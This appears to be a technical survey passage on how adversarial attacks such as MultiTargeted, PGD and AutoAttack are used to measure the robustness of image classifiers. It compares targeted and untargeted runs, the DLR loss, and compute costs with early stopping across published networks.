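Two of the three networks came from Xie and colleagues (2018). One was a standard network with 152 layers, and the other added "denoise" blocks, extra layers meant to clean up its internal signals. The denoising network looked more robust under PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted, so its apparent advantage came from the weakness of the untargeted PGD attack.

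Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the number of reachable classes. Xie and colleagues had shown that the denoise network was better at resisting attacks towards random targets. If this means it has fewer reachable classes, untargeted restarts should be less reliable on it, as they were on the random linear classifiers. This explanation is plausible, but testing it directly would require counting each network's reachable classes. The result doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues, since a network can be harder to push towards a random class but just as easy to push into some error.

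### Why MNIST is different

Gowal and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to curvature. Mądry's MNIST network does not behave linearly near the test images, so even a run towards the right target class can stop at a local peak. The attack then needs many attempts at that class, but MultiTargeted makes only a ninth as many attempts at each class as PGD makes in total.

A small calculation makes the trade-off clear. Suppose only one wrong class is reachable, a run towards it succeeds with probability $q$, and an untargeted run succeeds with probability $p$. With 20 restarts per class, MultiTargeted succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^{20}$, and PGD with 180 restarts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^{180}$. MultiTargeted is ahead exactly when

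$$q > 1 - (1-p)^9,$$

that is, when one run towards the right class is more likely to succeed than nine untargeted runs together. For a linear classifier $q$ is 1, so targets can't lose. On a strongly curved network, $q$ might be 0.02 and $p$ 0.01. MultiTargeted then breaks the image 33% of the time and PGD 84% of the time, even though each run towards the right class is twice as likely to succeed as an untargeted one.

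To measure how linear a network is, Gowal and colleagues took ten test images, drew 100 random points within the budget around each, and computed the gradient of every logit at each point. In a linear network, each logit has the same gradient at all 100 points. They put the gradients into a matrix and computed its singular values, only one of which is above zero for a linear network. The more steeply the singular values fall off, the closer the network is to linear. By this measure, a small MNIST network was closer to linear than two larger ones, and CIFAR-10 networks were closer to linear than MNIST networks.

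They then attacked the three MNIST networks, with a budget of 0.3:

| MNIST network | PGD, 180,000 evaluations | MultiTargeted, 180,000 evaluations | MultiTargeted, 1.62 million evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Their own, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Their own, small | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

With equal computation, MultiTargeted beat PGD on the small network but did worse on both larger ones, by 40 and 98 images. With nine times as much computation, it roughly caught up. More restarts also helped PGD on Mądry's MNIST network, where accuracy fell from 88.49% with 180 restarts to 88.21% with 1,800, but they did almost nothing on CIFAR-10. These results fit well with the explanation that MultiTargeted lacked only attempts per class.

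The singular values support it less strongly. A network with only one non-zero singular value is not necessarily linear, although Gowal and colleagues write that it is. Its gradients may all lie along one line but change in length and sign from point to point. The two-humped classifier in the previous section has a single input, so its gradients have only one singular value, but a targeted run can still get stuck on the lower hump.

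Another problem with comparing the datasets is that the MNIST budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. A smooth curve looks straighter over a shorter distance, so part of the difference may come from the budgets rather than the networks. Random points may also miss the curvature that matters most, since Paiton and colleagues found that the borders between classes curve more in the directions that attacks use. Something other than linearity could explain the pattern, because there are only three MNIST networks and one is much smaller and less robust than the others.

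### Use alongside AutoAttack

After AutoAttack appeared in 2020, the DeepMind group kept using MultiTargeted and combined it with the new attack. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) tested their networks with Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss and then on the DLR loss, using five restarts of 100 steps for each loss. They then ran MultiTargeted with ten restarts of 200 steps. If the ten restarts are for each wrong class, as in the 2019 paper, MultiTargeted accounts for 18,000 of the 19,000 gradient evaluations per image.

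The mixture left accuracy at 57.14% and 56.82% on two of their own CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 57.20% and 56.86% for the standard AutoAttack. On two networks from other groups, accuracy under the mixture was lower by 0.04 and 0.06 points. These differences amount to four to six images in 10,000.

Addepalli and colleagues added MultiTargeted to the full AutoAttack on two larger CIFAR-10 networks. This lowered robust accuracy by only 0.02 points on one and 0.01 on the other, and they concluded that AutoAttack was sufficient. MultiTargeted alone did almost as well as AutoAttack's four attacks together. Both left 56.17% robust accuracy on the first network, and on the second MultiTargeted left 58.06% and AutoAttack 58.04%. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, MultiTargeted was slightly weaker, leaving 30.49% compared with AutoAttack's 30.35%.

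Researchers no longer need to run MultiTargeted separately to get a credible robustness figure. RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust networks, relies on AutoAttack, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) evaluates a new defence with a single-step attack, PGD, a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and AutoAttack, but not MultiTargeted. Such evaluations still include one run per class, though, because Croce and Hein built targeted runs into AutoAttack.

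## AutoAttack in 2020: five untargeted restarts against nine target classes

The first version of AutoAttack, from March 2020, had no targeted runs. Three of its four attacks followed gradients towards any wrong class, with five restarts each, and the fourth was a random search. In August, Croce and Hein replaced two of the three gradient attacks with targeted attacks that make one run towards each of nine wrong classes. Their paper compares the old and new versions on 45 networks, far more than Gowal and colleagues had tested, but it doesn't give the two the same number of steps.

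### The four attacks

The standard version runs four attacks in a fixed order, with the same settings for every network:

1. **APGD on the cross-entropy loss.** One untargeted run of 100 steps.
2. **Targeted APGD on the DLR loss.** One run of 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. **Targeted FAB.** One run of 100 steps for each of the same nine classes. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so it doesn't need a budget in advance.
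4. **Square Attack.** A random search that changes square patches of the image and keeps a change if it helps. It uses no gradients, only the network's outputs, and may query the network 5,000 times.

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. They cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and 9 of the 999 on ImageNet.

On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, targeted APGD alone left 44.28% of the images unbroken and all four attacks left 44.04%, so the other three broke only 24 more of the 10,000 images. They matter more when a network's gradients are misleading. One of the 45 networks sets all but the largest signals in each layer to zero, so its outputs jump as the image changes. Targeted FAB broke none of the images that this network classified correctly. Targeted APGD left 32.34% of the images unbroken, Square Attack left 20.44%, and the four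 together left 18.50%.

### How Auto-PGD halves its step

With plain PGD, the user must choose a step size, and the best choice varies by network. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and halves it when progress stalls. Each update combines 75% of an ordinary PGD step with 25% of the previous update.

In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

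- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the best loss so far hasn't improved since then.

At the first check, for example, the attack halves its step size if 16 or fewer of the 22 steps raised the loss. After each halving, it continues from the best point so far. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and falls to 0.125/255 for the last few steps if the attack halves it at every check. The early stretches between checks are long so that the attack can explore the whole budget before it settles on one area.

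Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which used three step sizes, each with and without momentum (adding a share of the previous move to the next one). Every attack had five restarts of 100 steps. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks with the cross-entropy loss, on 37 with the margin loss and on 35 with the DLR loss. This comparison favours PGD, because Croce and Hein picked its best version for each network after seeing the results.

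### The DLR loss and its targeted form

The difference of logits ratio divides the margin loss by another difference of logits:

$$L_{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third highest. Multiplying every logit by 100 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged. The denominator uses the third-highest logit instead of the second-highest. Otherwise, the numerator would be exactly minus the denominator for every correctly classified image, and the loss for those images would always be −1.

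The targeted form has the same problem one rank lower. If the target has the third-highest logit, $z_y - z_t$ equals $z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}$, and the loss is stuck at −1 with no slope to follow. Croce and Hein therefore use the average of the third and fourth logits:

$$L_{DLR,t} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}.$$

This needs a fourth logit, so the targeted form works only for classifiers with at least four classes.

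Suppose an image of a cat has logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog, 1 for truck and 0 for ship, and the attacker targets truck.

| Logits (cat, dog, truck, ship) | Untargeted DLR | Truck as target, old denominator | Truck as target, new denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | −0.50 | −1 | −0.89 |
| 5, 3, 2, 0 | −0.67 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 500, 300, 100, 0 | −0.50 | −1 | −0.89 |

In the second row the truck logit has risen, which is progress for an attacker who wants "truck", and only the new targeted loss increases. In the third row the classifier is 100 times more "confident", and all three losses are the same as in the first row. The cross-entropy loss would fail here because its gradient would round to 0.

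The untargeted loss fell in the second row because the higher truck logit makes its denominator smaller. An untargeted run therefore lowers the truck logit while it raises the dog logit. At the first row, the gradient of the loss is +0.25 for the dog logit and −0.125 each for the cat and truck logits. The gradient of the margin loss would be +1 for dog, −1 for cat and 0 for truck. If truck is the only class the attacker can reach, the untargeted DLR loss moves the attack away from it, at least at first.

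In the comparison on 43 networks, the margin loss did worse than DLR by up to 21 points and never beat it by more than 5. Croce and Hein preferred DLR because its failures are less severe.

### Why untargeted FAB became too expensive

On the page that accompanies their *AutoAttack* code, Croce and Hein (2020) explain that they made the August 2020 change because the targeted versions work on datasets with many classes and make the evaluation faster and more accurate. The point about many classes mostly concerns FAB.

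*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes FAB, which treats the network as linear around the current image at each step, as DeepFool does. FAB estimates the distance to the border between the correct class and each wrong class, then moves slightly past the nearest border, choosing a landing point that is pulled towards the original image. When it finds a misclassified image, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues, so that later misclassified images tend to lie closer to the original.

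FAB needs the gradient of every logit to find the nearest border, which means 10 gradients per step on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. Software can compute them in one call, but the work and memory still grow with the number of classes. For one 224 × 224 colour image, the 1,000 gradients for each step contain about 150 million numbers and take up 600 megabytes. The targeted version fixes the class $t$ in advance and needs only the gradient of $z_t - z_y$, however many classes there are.

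An untargeted APGD step needs only one gradient, however many classes there are. Croce and Hein switched APGD with the DLR loss to targeted runs because these succeeded on more images. They left the cross-entropy version untargeted because it was widely used and gave the best results on defences that involve randomness. AutoAttack+, an option that needs more computation, runs both the untargeted and targeted versions of the DLR and FAB attacks.

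### Results on 45 networks

In the comparison, the untargeted attacks had five random restarts and the targeted attacks had one run for each of the nine target classes. Every run took 100 steps. The table lists the robust accuracy for some of the networks.

| Network | APGD-DLR, 5 restarts | APGD-DLR, 9 targets | FAB, 5 restarts | FAB, 9 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 46.03% | 44.28% | 45.41% | 44.75% |
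| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 54.04% | 53.10% | 53.79% | 53.45% |
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 62.03% | 56.27% | 58.20% | 56.81% |
| Kim and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 48.41% | 35.93% | 38.88% | 35.41% |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 49.40% | 37.54% | 40.36% | 38.99% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 31.66% | 28.48% | not run | 28.74% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | 32.0% | 27.7% | not run | 28.4% |
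| Mądry, MNIST | 89.75% | 90.57% | 91.75% | 93.69% |

Outside MNIST, the targeted runs were stronger on 35 of 36 networks for APGD and on 29 of 32 for FAB. The one exception for APGD was the network with jumping outputs.

Of the 24 CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, 17 lost between 0.5 and 3.4 points when targeted APGD replaced the untargeted version, and the other seven lost between 5.8 and 12.5. FAB gained less from targets, with a median of 0.41 points against 2.75 for APGD. But its seven largest gains, from 1.4 to 4.7 points, came on the same seven networks, and on the rest it never gained more than 0.7. The two attacks use different losses and choose classes differently but had trouble with the same networks, so the cause probably lies in the networks.

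On MNIST the result mostly reversed. Targeted APGD was weaker than the untargeted version on six of the nine networks, stronger on two and equal on one, and targeted FAB was weaker on eight. The differences for APGD were at most 1.4 points. Gowal and colleagues had explained their own MNIST results by saying that strongly curved networks need several attempts per class. That explanation fits these results too, since each class got only one attempt. Croce and Hein kept the targeted versions anyway, because Square Attack was stronger than both on MNIST.

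### How much of the gain comes from extra steps

Untargeted APGD ran five restarts of 100 steps, 500 in total, and targeted APGD ran 100 steps for each of nine target classes, 900 in total. The targeted version used 80% more computation, which could explain part of its advantage.

The paper contains enough numbers for a rough estimate. For the cross-entropy loss, Croce and Hein report the accuracy after one run and, in an appendix, after five. The difference is the effect of four extra restarts, which is also how many the untargeted DLR attack would need to reach 900 steps.

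| Network | Drop from four extra cross-entropy restarts | Drop from nine targets instead of five DLR restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 0.19 points | 1.75 points |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 points | 0.94 points |
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.31 points | 5.76 points |
| Kim and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 1.84 points | 12.48 points |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 2.04 points | 11.86 points |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.1 points | 4.3 points |

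If restarts help the DLR loss about as much as they help cross-entropy, the extra steps explain at most about a fifth of the gain on these networks. The share is probably smaller, because the sixth to ninth restarts usually find fewer new errors than the second to fifth. In their 2019 equal-budget comparison, Gowal and colleagues similarly found that PGD on CIFAR-10 hardly improved with more restarts.

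FAB gives a cleaner test because its targeted version uses fewer gradients. On CIFAR-10, five untargeted restarts of 100 steps, with ten gradients per step, take 5,000 gradients per image, while the nine targeted runs take 900. Targeted FAB was still the stronger attack on most networks. On MNIST, targeted APGD was weaker than the untargeted version despite taking 80% more steps.

On some networks, the choice of baseline matters more than the number of steps. DLR was a poor untargeted loss on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, where five cross-entropy restarts left 44.56% robust accuracy, only 0.28 points more than the nine targets did. Gowal and colleagues had measured a gap of 0.46 points on the same network with equal and very large budgets, which is closer to 0.28 than to the 1.75-point gap with DLR. Cross-entropy was also the better untargeted loss on the ImageNet network, but the targets still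 beat it by 3.2 points. Comparing against DLR therefore exaggerates what targets add on Mądry's network, while on ImageNet most of the gain remains with cross-entropy as the baseline.

### Why the gap is large on some networks

Logit scaling is an obvious possible explanation, because it can make a cross-entropy attack fail. In the FAB paper, Croce and Hein found that such an attack failed on 90.2% of the images for a badly scaled CIFAR-10 network from Pang and colleagues.

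However, scaling can't explain the gap between untargeted and targeted runs, because the comparison uses only the DLR loss and FAB, and scaling affects neither. On Pang and colleagues' network, untargeted DLR already left only 0.49% robust accuracy, so targeted runs could lower it only slightly.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a better candidate. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two parts, one that raises the highest wrong logit and one that lowers the true logit. If the two point in opposite directions and the second is much larger, the attack follows the second, even when the error lies the other way. The paper gives a one-input example with two classes, in which the margin loss leads to one end of the range and the only error is at the other. A targeted run would not help there, since with two classes the targeted and untargeted losses are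 the same.

Ma and colleagues found this imbalance in six of 17 published defences. Croce and Hein's comparison included five of the six, and these account for six of the seven networks on which targets helped AutoAttack most. Three of the defences use label smoothing, which trains the network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. This tends to make the wrong logits nearly equal and their gradients small, so the true logit's gradient dominates.

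To check that label smoothing causes the problem, they trained the same kind of network on attacked images with and without it. Smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under their own attack, which is designed to avoid the imbalance, accuracy went from 44.70% to 44.54%, so smoothing had not made the network more robust.

They also ran targeted attacks with both the margin loss and the DLR loss, which separates the effect of the loss from that of the targets:

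| CIFAR-10 network | Margin loss, untargeted | Margin loss, nine targets | DLR, untargeted | DLR, nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.07% | 52.61% | 53.66% | 52.53% |
| Uesato and colleagues | 61.19% | 56.50% | 62.97% | 56.16% |
| Kim and Wang | 60.68% | 48.40% | 50.54% | 35.94% |
| Zhang and Xu | 73.12% | 66.30% | 52.87% | 37.53% |

The two targeted attacks differ by only 0.08 points on the TRADES network, but by almost 29 points on Zhang and Xu's network, which uses label smoothing. Trying every class with the margin loss is therefore far from enough on that network. Restarts helped even less, as PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each still left 70.70% of a sample of 1,000 images correctly classified.

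The weights of the DLR loss may explain why it copes better. If the truck logit of the cat image is raised to 2.9, the wrong classes become nearly equal, as they would be after label smoothing. The untargeted DLR loss then pushes the dog logit up 21 times as strongly as it pushes the cat logit down, so the true logit, whose gradient dominates on these networks, has almost no influence. However, the loss also pushes strongly against truck, which is nearly as promising as dog. Targeted runs address this by giving truck its own run, which may be why the DLR loss and the targets work so well together.

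Untargeted attacks can also close much of the large gap. Ma and colleagues' attack spends its first 20 steps either raising the highest wrong logit or lowering the true one, alternating between restarts, and then 80 steps on the full margin loss. On the four networks with the strongest imbalance, the untargeted version of this attack closed between half and nine-tenths of the gap between untargeted and targeted DLR. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) switched between losses within a single run, which beat each loss on its own on all 25 networks they tested.

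The seventh network with a large gap is the very deep one from Uesato and colleagues, and imbalance doesn't seem to explain it. Ma and colleagues did not count it among the defences affected by imbalance. Switching from untargeted to targeted attacks lowered its accuracy by about 5 points with the margin loss and 7 with DLR, to nearly the same figure. This would be expected if the untargeted runs had usable gradients but followed the wrong competing class, as in the one-input example of 2019, where the class with the highest logit could not be reached.

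## What the extra targets cost when work stops at an image's first error

AutoAttack's nine targeted APGD runs take about 1,800 passes on an image that resists all of them. If the first run succeeds and the code then stops attacking that image, 200 passes are enough. The average number of passes per image therefore depends on how many images survive each run and on how soon the code stops attacking the others.

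### Where the code checks for errors

An attack can drop a misclassified image in the middle of a run, before the next target, or before the next attack in a sequence. AutoAttack's code drops these images before each new target and each new attack, but not in the middle of an APGD run.

The code first classifies the unaltered images and counts any that the network gets wrong as errors, without attacking them. Before each of the nine targets, it selects the images that the network still gets right and attacks only those. Every selected image goes through all 100 steps. If the predicted label changes at step 5, the code stores that version as the adversarial example and continues for another 95 steps. One reason may be that the same function also returns the point with the highest loss, which is useful for training and takes the full run to find.

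Torchattacks, a Python library of attacks, handles targeted APGD in the same way, but by default it runs 10 steps instead of 100 and tries every wrong class. In both versions, a run takes two passes per step, plus two to compute a gradient at the starting point and one to rank the classes, for a total of 203 passes with 100 steps and 23 with 10. With the library's defaults, attacking nine targets takes about as many passes as one 100-step run, so the result is not comparable with AutoAttack's.

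Square Attack, the random search at the end of AutoAttack, stops partway through a run. In the Torchattacks version, each query covers only the images the attack hasn't yet broken, and the loop ends when none are left. Stopping early matters more for Square than for APGD because one Square run can take 5,000 passes.

### The cost per image

Suppose an attack makes up to $T$ targeted runs of $K$ steps each. Without stopping, every image takes $2KT$ passes. If the attack drops broken images between targets, only the survivors pay for the next run. Let $S_j$ be the share of all test images that are still unbroken when run $j$ begins. The average cost per image is then

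$$C = 2K\,(S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_T).$$

$S_1$ is the accuracy on unaltered images if no other attack comes first. The table applies the formula to two made-up networks with nine targets and 100 steps per run. At the end, the robust network still classifies 55% of the images correctly, and the weak one 5%.

| Surviving at the start of run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
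| Robust network | 90% | 65% | 60% | 58% | 57% | 56% | 56% | 55% | 55% | 1,104 |
| Weak network | 90% | 20% | 10% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 306 |

Without stopping, both networks would take 1,800 passes. Stopping saves 83% on the weak network but only 39% on the robust one. An image that no run breaks goes through every run, so none of the shares can fall below the final robust accuracy $r$. The attack therefore takes at least $2KTr$ passes, and the saving cannot exceed $1 - r$. As networks become more robust, the same attack takes more computation.

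APGD doesn't stop in the middle of a run when an image breaks, but stopping there would save few additional passes on robust networks, which people most want to test. Each image breaks only once, so stopping mid-run can save at most one run per broken image. In the example, that is an average of 0.35 × 200 = 70 passes per image for the robust network, or 6% of its total, and 0.85 × 200 = 170 for the weak network, more than half of its total.

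The order of the targets affects the number of runs but not the final accuracy, apart from variation due to random starts. Suppose the attack can succeed on an image with only one of the nine wrong classes as its target. It needs one run if the ranking puts that class first, and five on average if the order is random. A robust image takes nine runs in any order.

### Measured costs on four networks

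Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack's four attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a budget of 8/255 and recorded the result after each attack. They used their own version of the code, which let them switch parts on and off. Model M1 is a convolutional network trained with extra images from a diffusion model (an image generator), and M2 is a smaller one trained in a similar way. M3 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. M4 uses the defence with jumping outputs described earlier.

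Each cell gives the share of images that the network gets wrong, with the average number of passes so far in brackets.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | + targeted APGD | + targeted FAB | + Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 28.6% (196) | 32.2% (1,440) | 32.2% (3,290) | 32.2% (6,683) |
| M2 | 38.8% (186) | 41.4% (1,260) | 41.4% (2,859) | 41.4% (5,792) |
| M3 | 40.3% (195) | 41.8% (1,262) | 41.9% (2,848) | 41.9% (5,755) |
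| M4 | 64.3% (142) | 75.6% (629) | 75.6% (1,267) | 86.5% (1,818) |

These runs began at the unaltered image. Random starting points changed the final figures for M1 to M3 by at most 0.1 points.

The paper calculates these success rates over all 1,000 images, which leaves unclear whether an image misclassified before the attack counts as a success. It almost certainly does. Scionis and colleagues, from the same research group, later ran AutoAttack on what appears to be the same network as M1 and reported a robust accuracy of 67.8%, which is exactly 100 minus 32.2. Robust accuracy counts images misclassified before the attack as errors, so the success rate must count them as successes.

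The first attack therefore caused fewer errors than the 28.6% suggests. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 93.4% accuracy on unaltered images for a larger network trained by the same method as M1. If M1 is similar, about 7 of the 28.6 points were errors before any attack, and the untargeted run added about 22. This doesn't affect the 3.6 points that the targeted runs added, because they are the difference between two totals that both include those earlier errors.

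On M1, the targeted APGD runs took 1,244 passes per image (1,440 − 196) and broke 36 more of the 1,000 images, or about 34,600 passes for each extra broken image. The figure is about 41,300 for M2, 71,100 for M3 and 4,300 for M4.

Almost all of this computation goes to images that never break. On M1, 678 images survived every run, and at 1,800 passes each they account for about 98% of the targeted passes. For every image that the targets broke, there were 19 that took all nine runs for nothing. The price of an extra broken image is therefore roughly

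$$2KT \times \frac{r}{g},$$

where $g$ is the share of images that the targeted runs newly break. It rises when the network is more robust and when the first attack has left less to find, and both are true of M1 compared with M4. With a limit of 0.5 on the Euclidean size of the change, the targeted runs broke only 11 to 18 more images on M1, M2 and M3, and the price was between 67,000 and 137,000 passes.

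Using more restarts instead of targeted runs would not necessarily take fewer passes for each extra broken image. In Croce and Hein's results for Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, one cross-entropy run left 44.75% of the images unbroken, and four more restarts lowered this by 0.19 points. With early stopping, those restarts take about 360 passes per image, or about 190,000 for each extra broken image. The nine targeted runs left 44.28% unbroken, at least 0.47 points lower than the single run, and took about 800 passes per image, or at most 170,000 for each extra broken image. The two are close on this network, but later restarts tend to find fewer new errors, so they would take more passes for each one. On the networks where targets lowered accuracy by several points, the targeted runs took far fewer passes than restarts for each extra broken image.

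On a given network, run time is also roughly proportional to the number of passes. For M1, the first attack took 74 seconds on one graphics card, the first two together took 556 seconds and all four took 2,449 seconds, or 0.37 to 0.39 seconds per pass over the 1,000 images. A pass on M3 took almost three times as long, so pass counts can't be used to compare run times between networks.

### AutoAttack's worst case

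Melamed and colleagues added up the passes AutoAttack makes on an image that none of its attacks break. Subtracting each cumulative figure for M1 from the next gives the measured compute for each attack.

| Attack | Worst case | Measured on M1 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 200 | 196 |
| Targeted APGD, nine targets | 1,800 | 1,244 |
| Targeted FAB, nine targets | 2,727 | 1,850 |
| Square | 5,000 | 3,393 |
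| Total | 9,727 | 6,683 |

FAB takes three passes per step instead of two, plus three more per target. Each of Square's queries is one forward pass.

Early stopping saved 3,044 passes per image, or 31% of the worst case. FAB and Square used 68% of their worst-case passes, the same as the share of images that survived. The first attack broke more than a fifth of the images on M1 but still used 196 of 200 passes on average. This is consistent with the code, and it could not have happened if broken images had stopped partway.

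A simple estimate of AutoAttack's total cost follows. Every image pays about 200 passes for the first run, and the images that survive to the end pay the other 9,527:

$$C \approx 200 + 9{,}527\,r.$$

This estimate assumes that every image that breaks does so in the first run, and it ignores the passes saved on images the network misclassified before any attack. Scionis and colleagues counted AutoAttack's passes on 30 networks, using 1,000 images for each, and their measurements agree closely with the estimate.

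| Dataset and type of budget | Robust accuracy | Estimated passes | Measured passes | Saved compared with 9,727 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, per pixel | 0% | 200 | 195 | 98% |
| ImageNet, per pixel | 27.7% | 2,839 | 2,794 | 71% |
| CIFAR-10, per pixel | 51.1% | 5,068 | 5,073 | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, per pixel | 67.8% | 6,659 | 6,691 | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 77.1% | 7,545 | 7,566 | 22% |

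M4 is an exception. Square averaged 551 passes per image there, although the 13.5% of images that survived the attack should alone have brought the average to 675. Melis and colleagues don't explain the difference.

FAB and Square together took 78% of the passes on M1 and broke no further images. On M3 they broke one, using about 4.5 million passes over the 1,000 images. Melis and colleagues recommend using only the two APGD attacks on ordinary robust networks and keeping the full sequence for networks whose gradients may be misleading. This saves many passes, but a test on 1,000 images can't rule out a small loss in attack success. If FAB and Square could break a further 0.3% of all images, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of these about one time in 20. Croce and Hein's results on Mądry's network suggest a loss of about this size, since out of 10,000 images the other three attacks broke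 24 that targeted APGD had missed.

It can also be hard to know in advance whether a network's gradients are misleading. An evaluator could check by running Square on a random 100 of the images that survive the other attacks. This would take at most 500,000 passes, compared with 3.4 million for all of M1's survivors. On M4, Square broke 109 of the 244 survivors, so on a similar network it would break about 45 of the 100 and expose the problem.

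### When an untargeted run first saves time

AutoAttack begins with an untargeted run and passes only the images that survive it to the targeted runs. This leaves the targeted runs fewer images to attack, but it usually increases the total time.

Suppose the untargeted run has as many steps as a targeted one and breaks a share $f$ of the images it attacks. It costs one run on every image. In return, it saves the targeted runs that the images it breaks would otherwise have taken, which we can call $N$ on average. The extra cost, measured in runs per attacked image, is

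$$1 - fN.$$

If the first target would have broken the same images, $N$ is 1 and the average number of extra runs per image is $1 - f$, the share of images on which the untargeted run fails. Each of those images takes ten runs instead of nine, while the images that the untargeted run breaks take one run either way.

On M1, 714 of the 1,000 images survived the untargeted run, so that run added about 0.714 × 200 = 143 passes per image, a tenth of the 1,440 for both attacks. The estimate assumes that the first target would have broken every image that the untargeted run broke. Melis and colleagues never ran the targeted attack alone, so their measurements can't confirm the estimate.

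The untargeted run saves time only if $N$ is greater than $1/f$. M1 classified 93 of every 100 images correctly before the attack, and the untargeted run broke about 22 of those. So $f$ is about 0.24, and the run would have to save more than four targeted runs for each image it broke. With nine targets, $N$ can't exceed 9, so an untargeted run that breaks fewer than one image in nine never saves time. On an undefended network, where $f$ may be 0.95 or higher, the untargeted run adds almost no time overall, but it can't save much if the first target would have worked.

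A poor ranking of the targets changes the result. If each breakable image has only one reachable class and the targets are tried in random order, $N$ is 5. On M1, $fN$ would be about 1.2, and the untargeted run would save a fifth of a run per image. It saves even more on images that it breaks but no targeted run can, because each would have taken all nine runs and still counted as robust.

A shorter first run also helps. With 20 steps, it takes a fifth as long as a full run, so the extra time becomes $0.2 - fN$ runs. The first run then saves time overall if it breaks more than a fifth of the images, even with a perfect ranking. Whether 20 steps can break that many depends on the network.

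Starting with an untargeted run also gives a quick estimate. On M1, this run takes 196 passes per image, 3% of the computation, and shows that robust accuracy is at most 71.4%, which is 3.6 points above the final figure. An evaluator checking a claim of 75% could stop there. But high accuracy after one run proves little. On M4, the first run left 35.7% of the images unbroken, while the full sequence left only 13.5%.

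AutoAttack's untargeted run also uses a different loss from its targeted runs, so it may break images that they miss. If it does, it lowers the measured accuracy, and the extra tenth of computation makes the attack stronger. Melis and colleagues report only running totals, so their table doesn't show how many images the cross-entropy run alone can break.

### Giving up on images that look unbreakable

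Nearly all the targeted passes go to robust images, so an evaluator could save far more passes by giving up on those images early than by stopping once an image is broken. Adaptive Auto Attack, a method from 2022, stopped attacking images that looked hard to break and used its limited number of steps on the others.

Dropping an image once it is broken doesn't change the result, because the image already counts as an error. Dropping it earlier can raise the measured robust accuracy, because the image then counts as robust even if a later run would have broken it. The measured value is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, but it can be looser.

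For M1, the result depends on which images the evaluator abandons. The untargeted run left 714 images, and the targeted attacks broke 36 of them. Suppose the evaluator abandons half of the 714. If the choice is perfect, none of the 36 is abandoned, and the evaluator gets the same result with a little under half of the targeted passes. If the choice is random, the evaluator misses about 18 of the 36 and reports a robust accuracy of 69.6% instead of 67.8%. A real rule, such as abandoning the images whose loss is furthest from the point where the label changes, would fall somewhere in between.

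Such rules are least reliable on networks with misleading gradients, where a stalled attack is weak evidence that no error exists. On M4, 357 images survived the first run, and later attacks broke 222 of them. A rule that counted all 357 as robust would have made this network look much stronger than it is. An evaluator can test the rule by running the full attack on a random 100 of the abandoned images. If none of them breaks, fewer than about 3% of the abandoned images are breakable, with 95% confidence. With 357 abandoned images, that still allows an error of about one percentage point in robust accuracy.

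An attack can sometimes stop early on an unbroken image without risk of missing an error. The 2025 paper *Stop Walking in Circles!* uses the fact that PGD with a fixed step size often returns to a point it has already visited. From there it repeats the same steps forever, so further steps can't find anything new. This shortcut doesn't carry over directly to Auto-PGD, which changes its step size during the run and also uses its previous update.

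### Fewer steps and fewer images in 2026

Wang proposes a new final layer for robust networks and tests it with a reduced version of AutoAttack to save computation. He cuts the steps per run from 100 to 40, leaves out FAB, and uses a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. Using fewer steps and images reduces the passes for the APGD attacks to about a tenth. He argues that vulnerable images usually break within a few steps and that extra steps rarely help on robust ones. He concedes that the reduced attack misses some borderline images, and his accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than on the RobustBench leaderboard.

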